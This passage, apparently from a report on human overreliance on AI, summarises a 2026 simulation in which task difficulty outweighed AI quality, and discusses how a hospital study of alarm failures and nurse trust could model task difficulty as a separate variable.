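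*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a computer simulation. With a poor AI system, simulated users' overreliance rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones. A good system reduced this to 0.16 on hard tasks, but there was little overreliance to reduce on easy ones. Task difficulty had more than twice the influence of AI quality (0.29 against 0.12 on the simulation's sensitivity measure). The simulated users follow rules that the researchers wrote, so these results are predictions to test on people.

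A separate task score is probably most useful in product terms. Suppose the alarm's failures reduce trust more when the readings are easy to judge. If the context score mixes difficulty with an irrelevant item such as noise, the product of failures and context explains half as much variance as the product of failures and difficulty, for the same reason as in the averaging example. A hospital could avoid this loss without a fourth group by entering difficulty as a separate variable. With 300 nurses, it would also do better to choose one or two such products in advance than to estimate all 15 terms.
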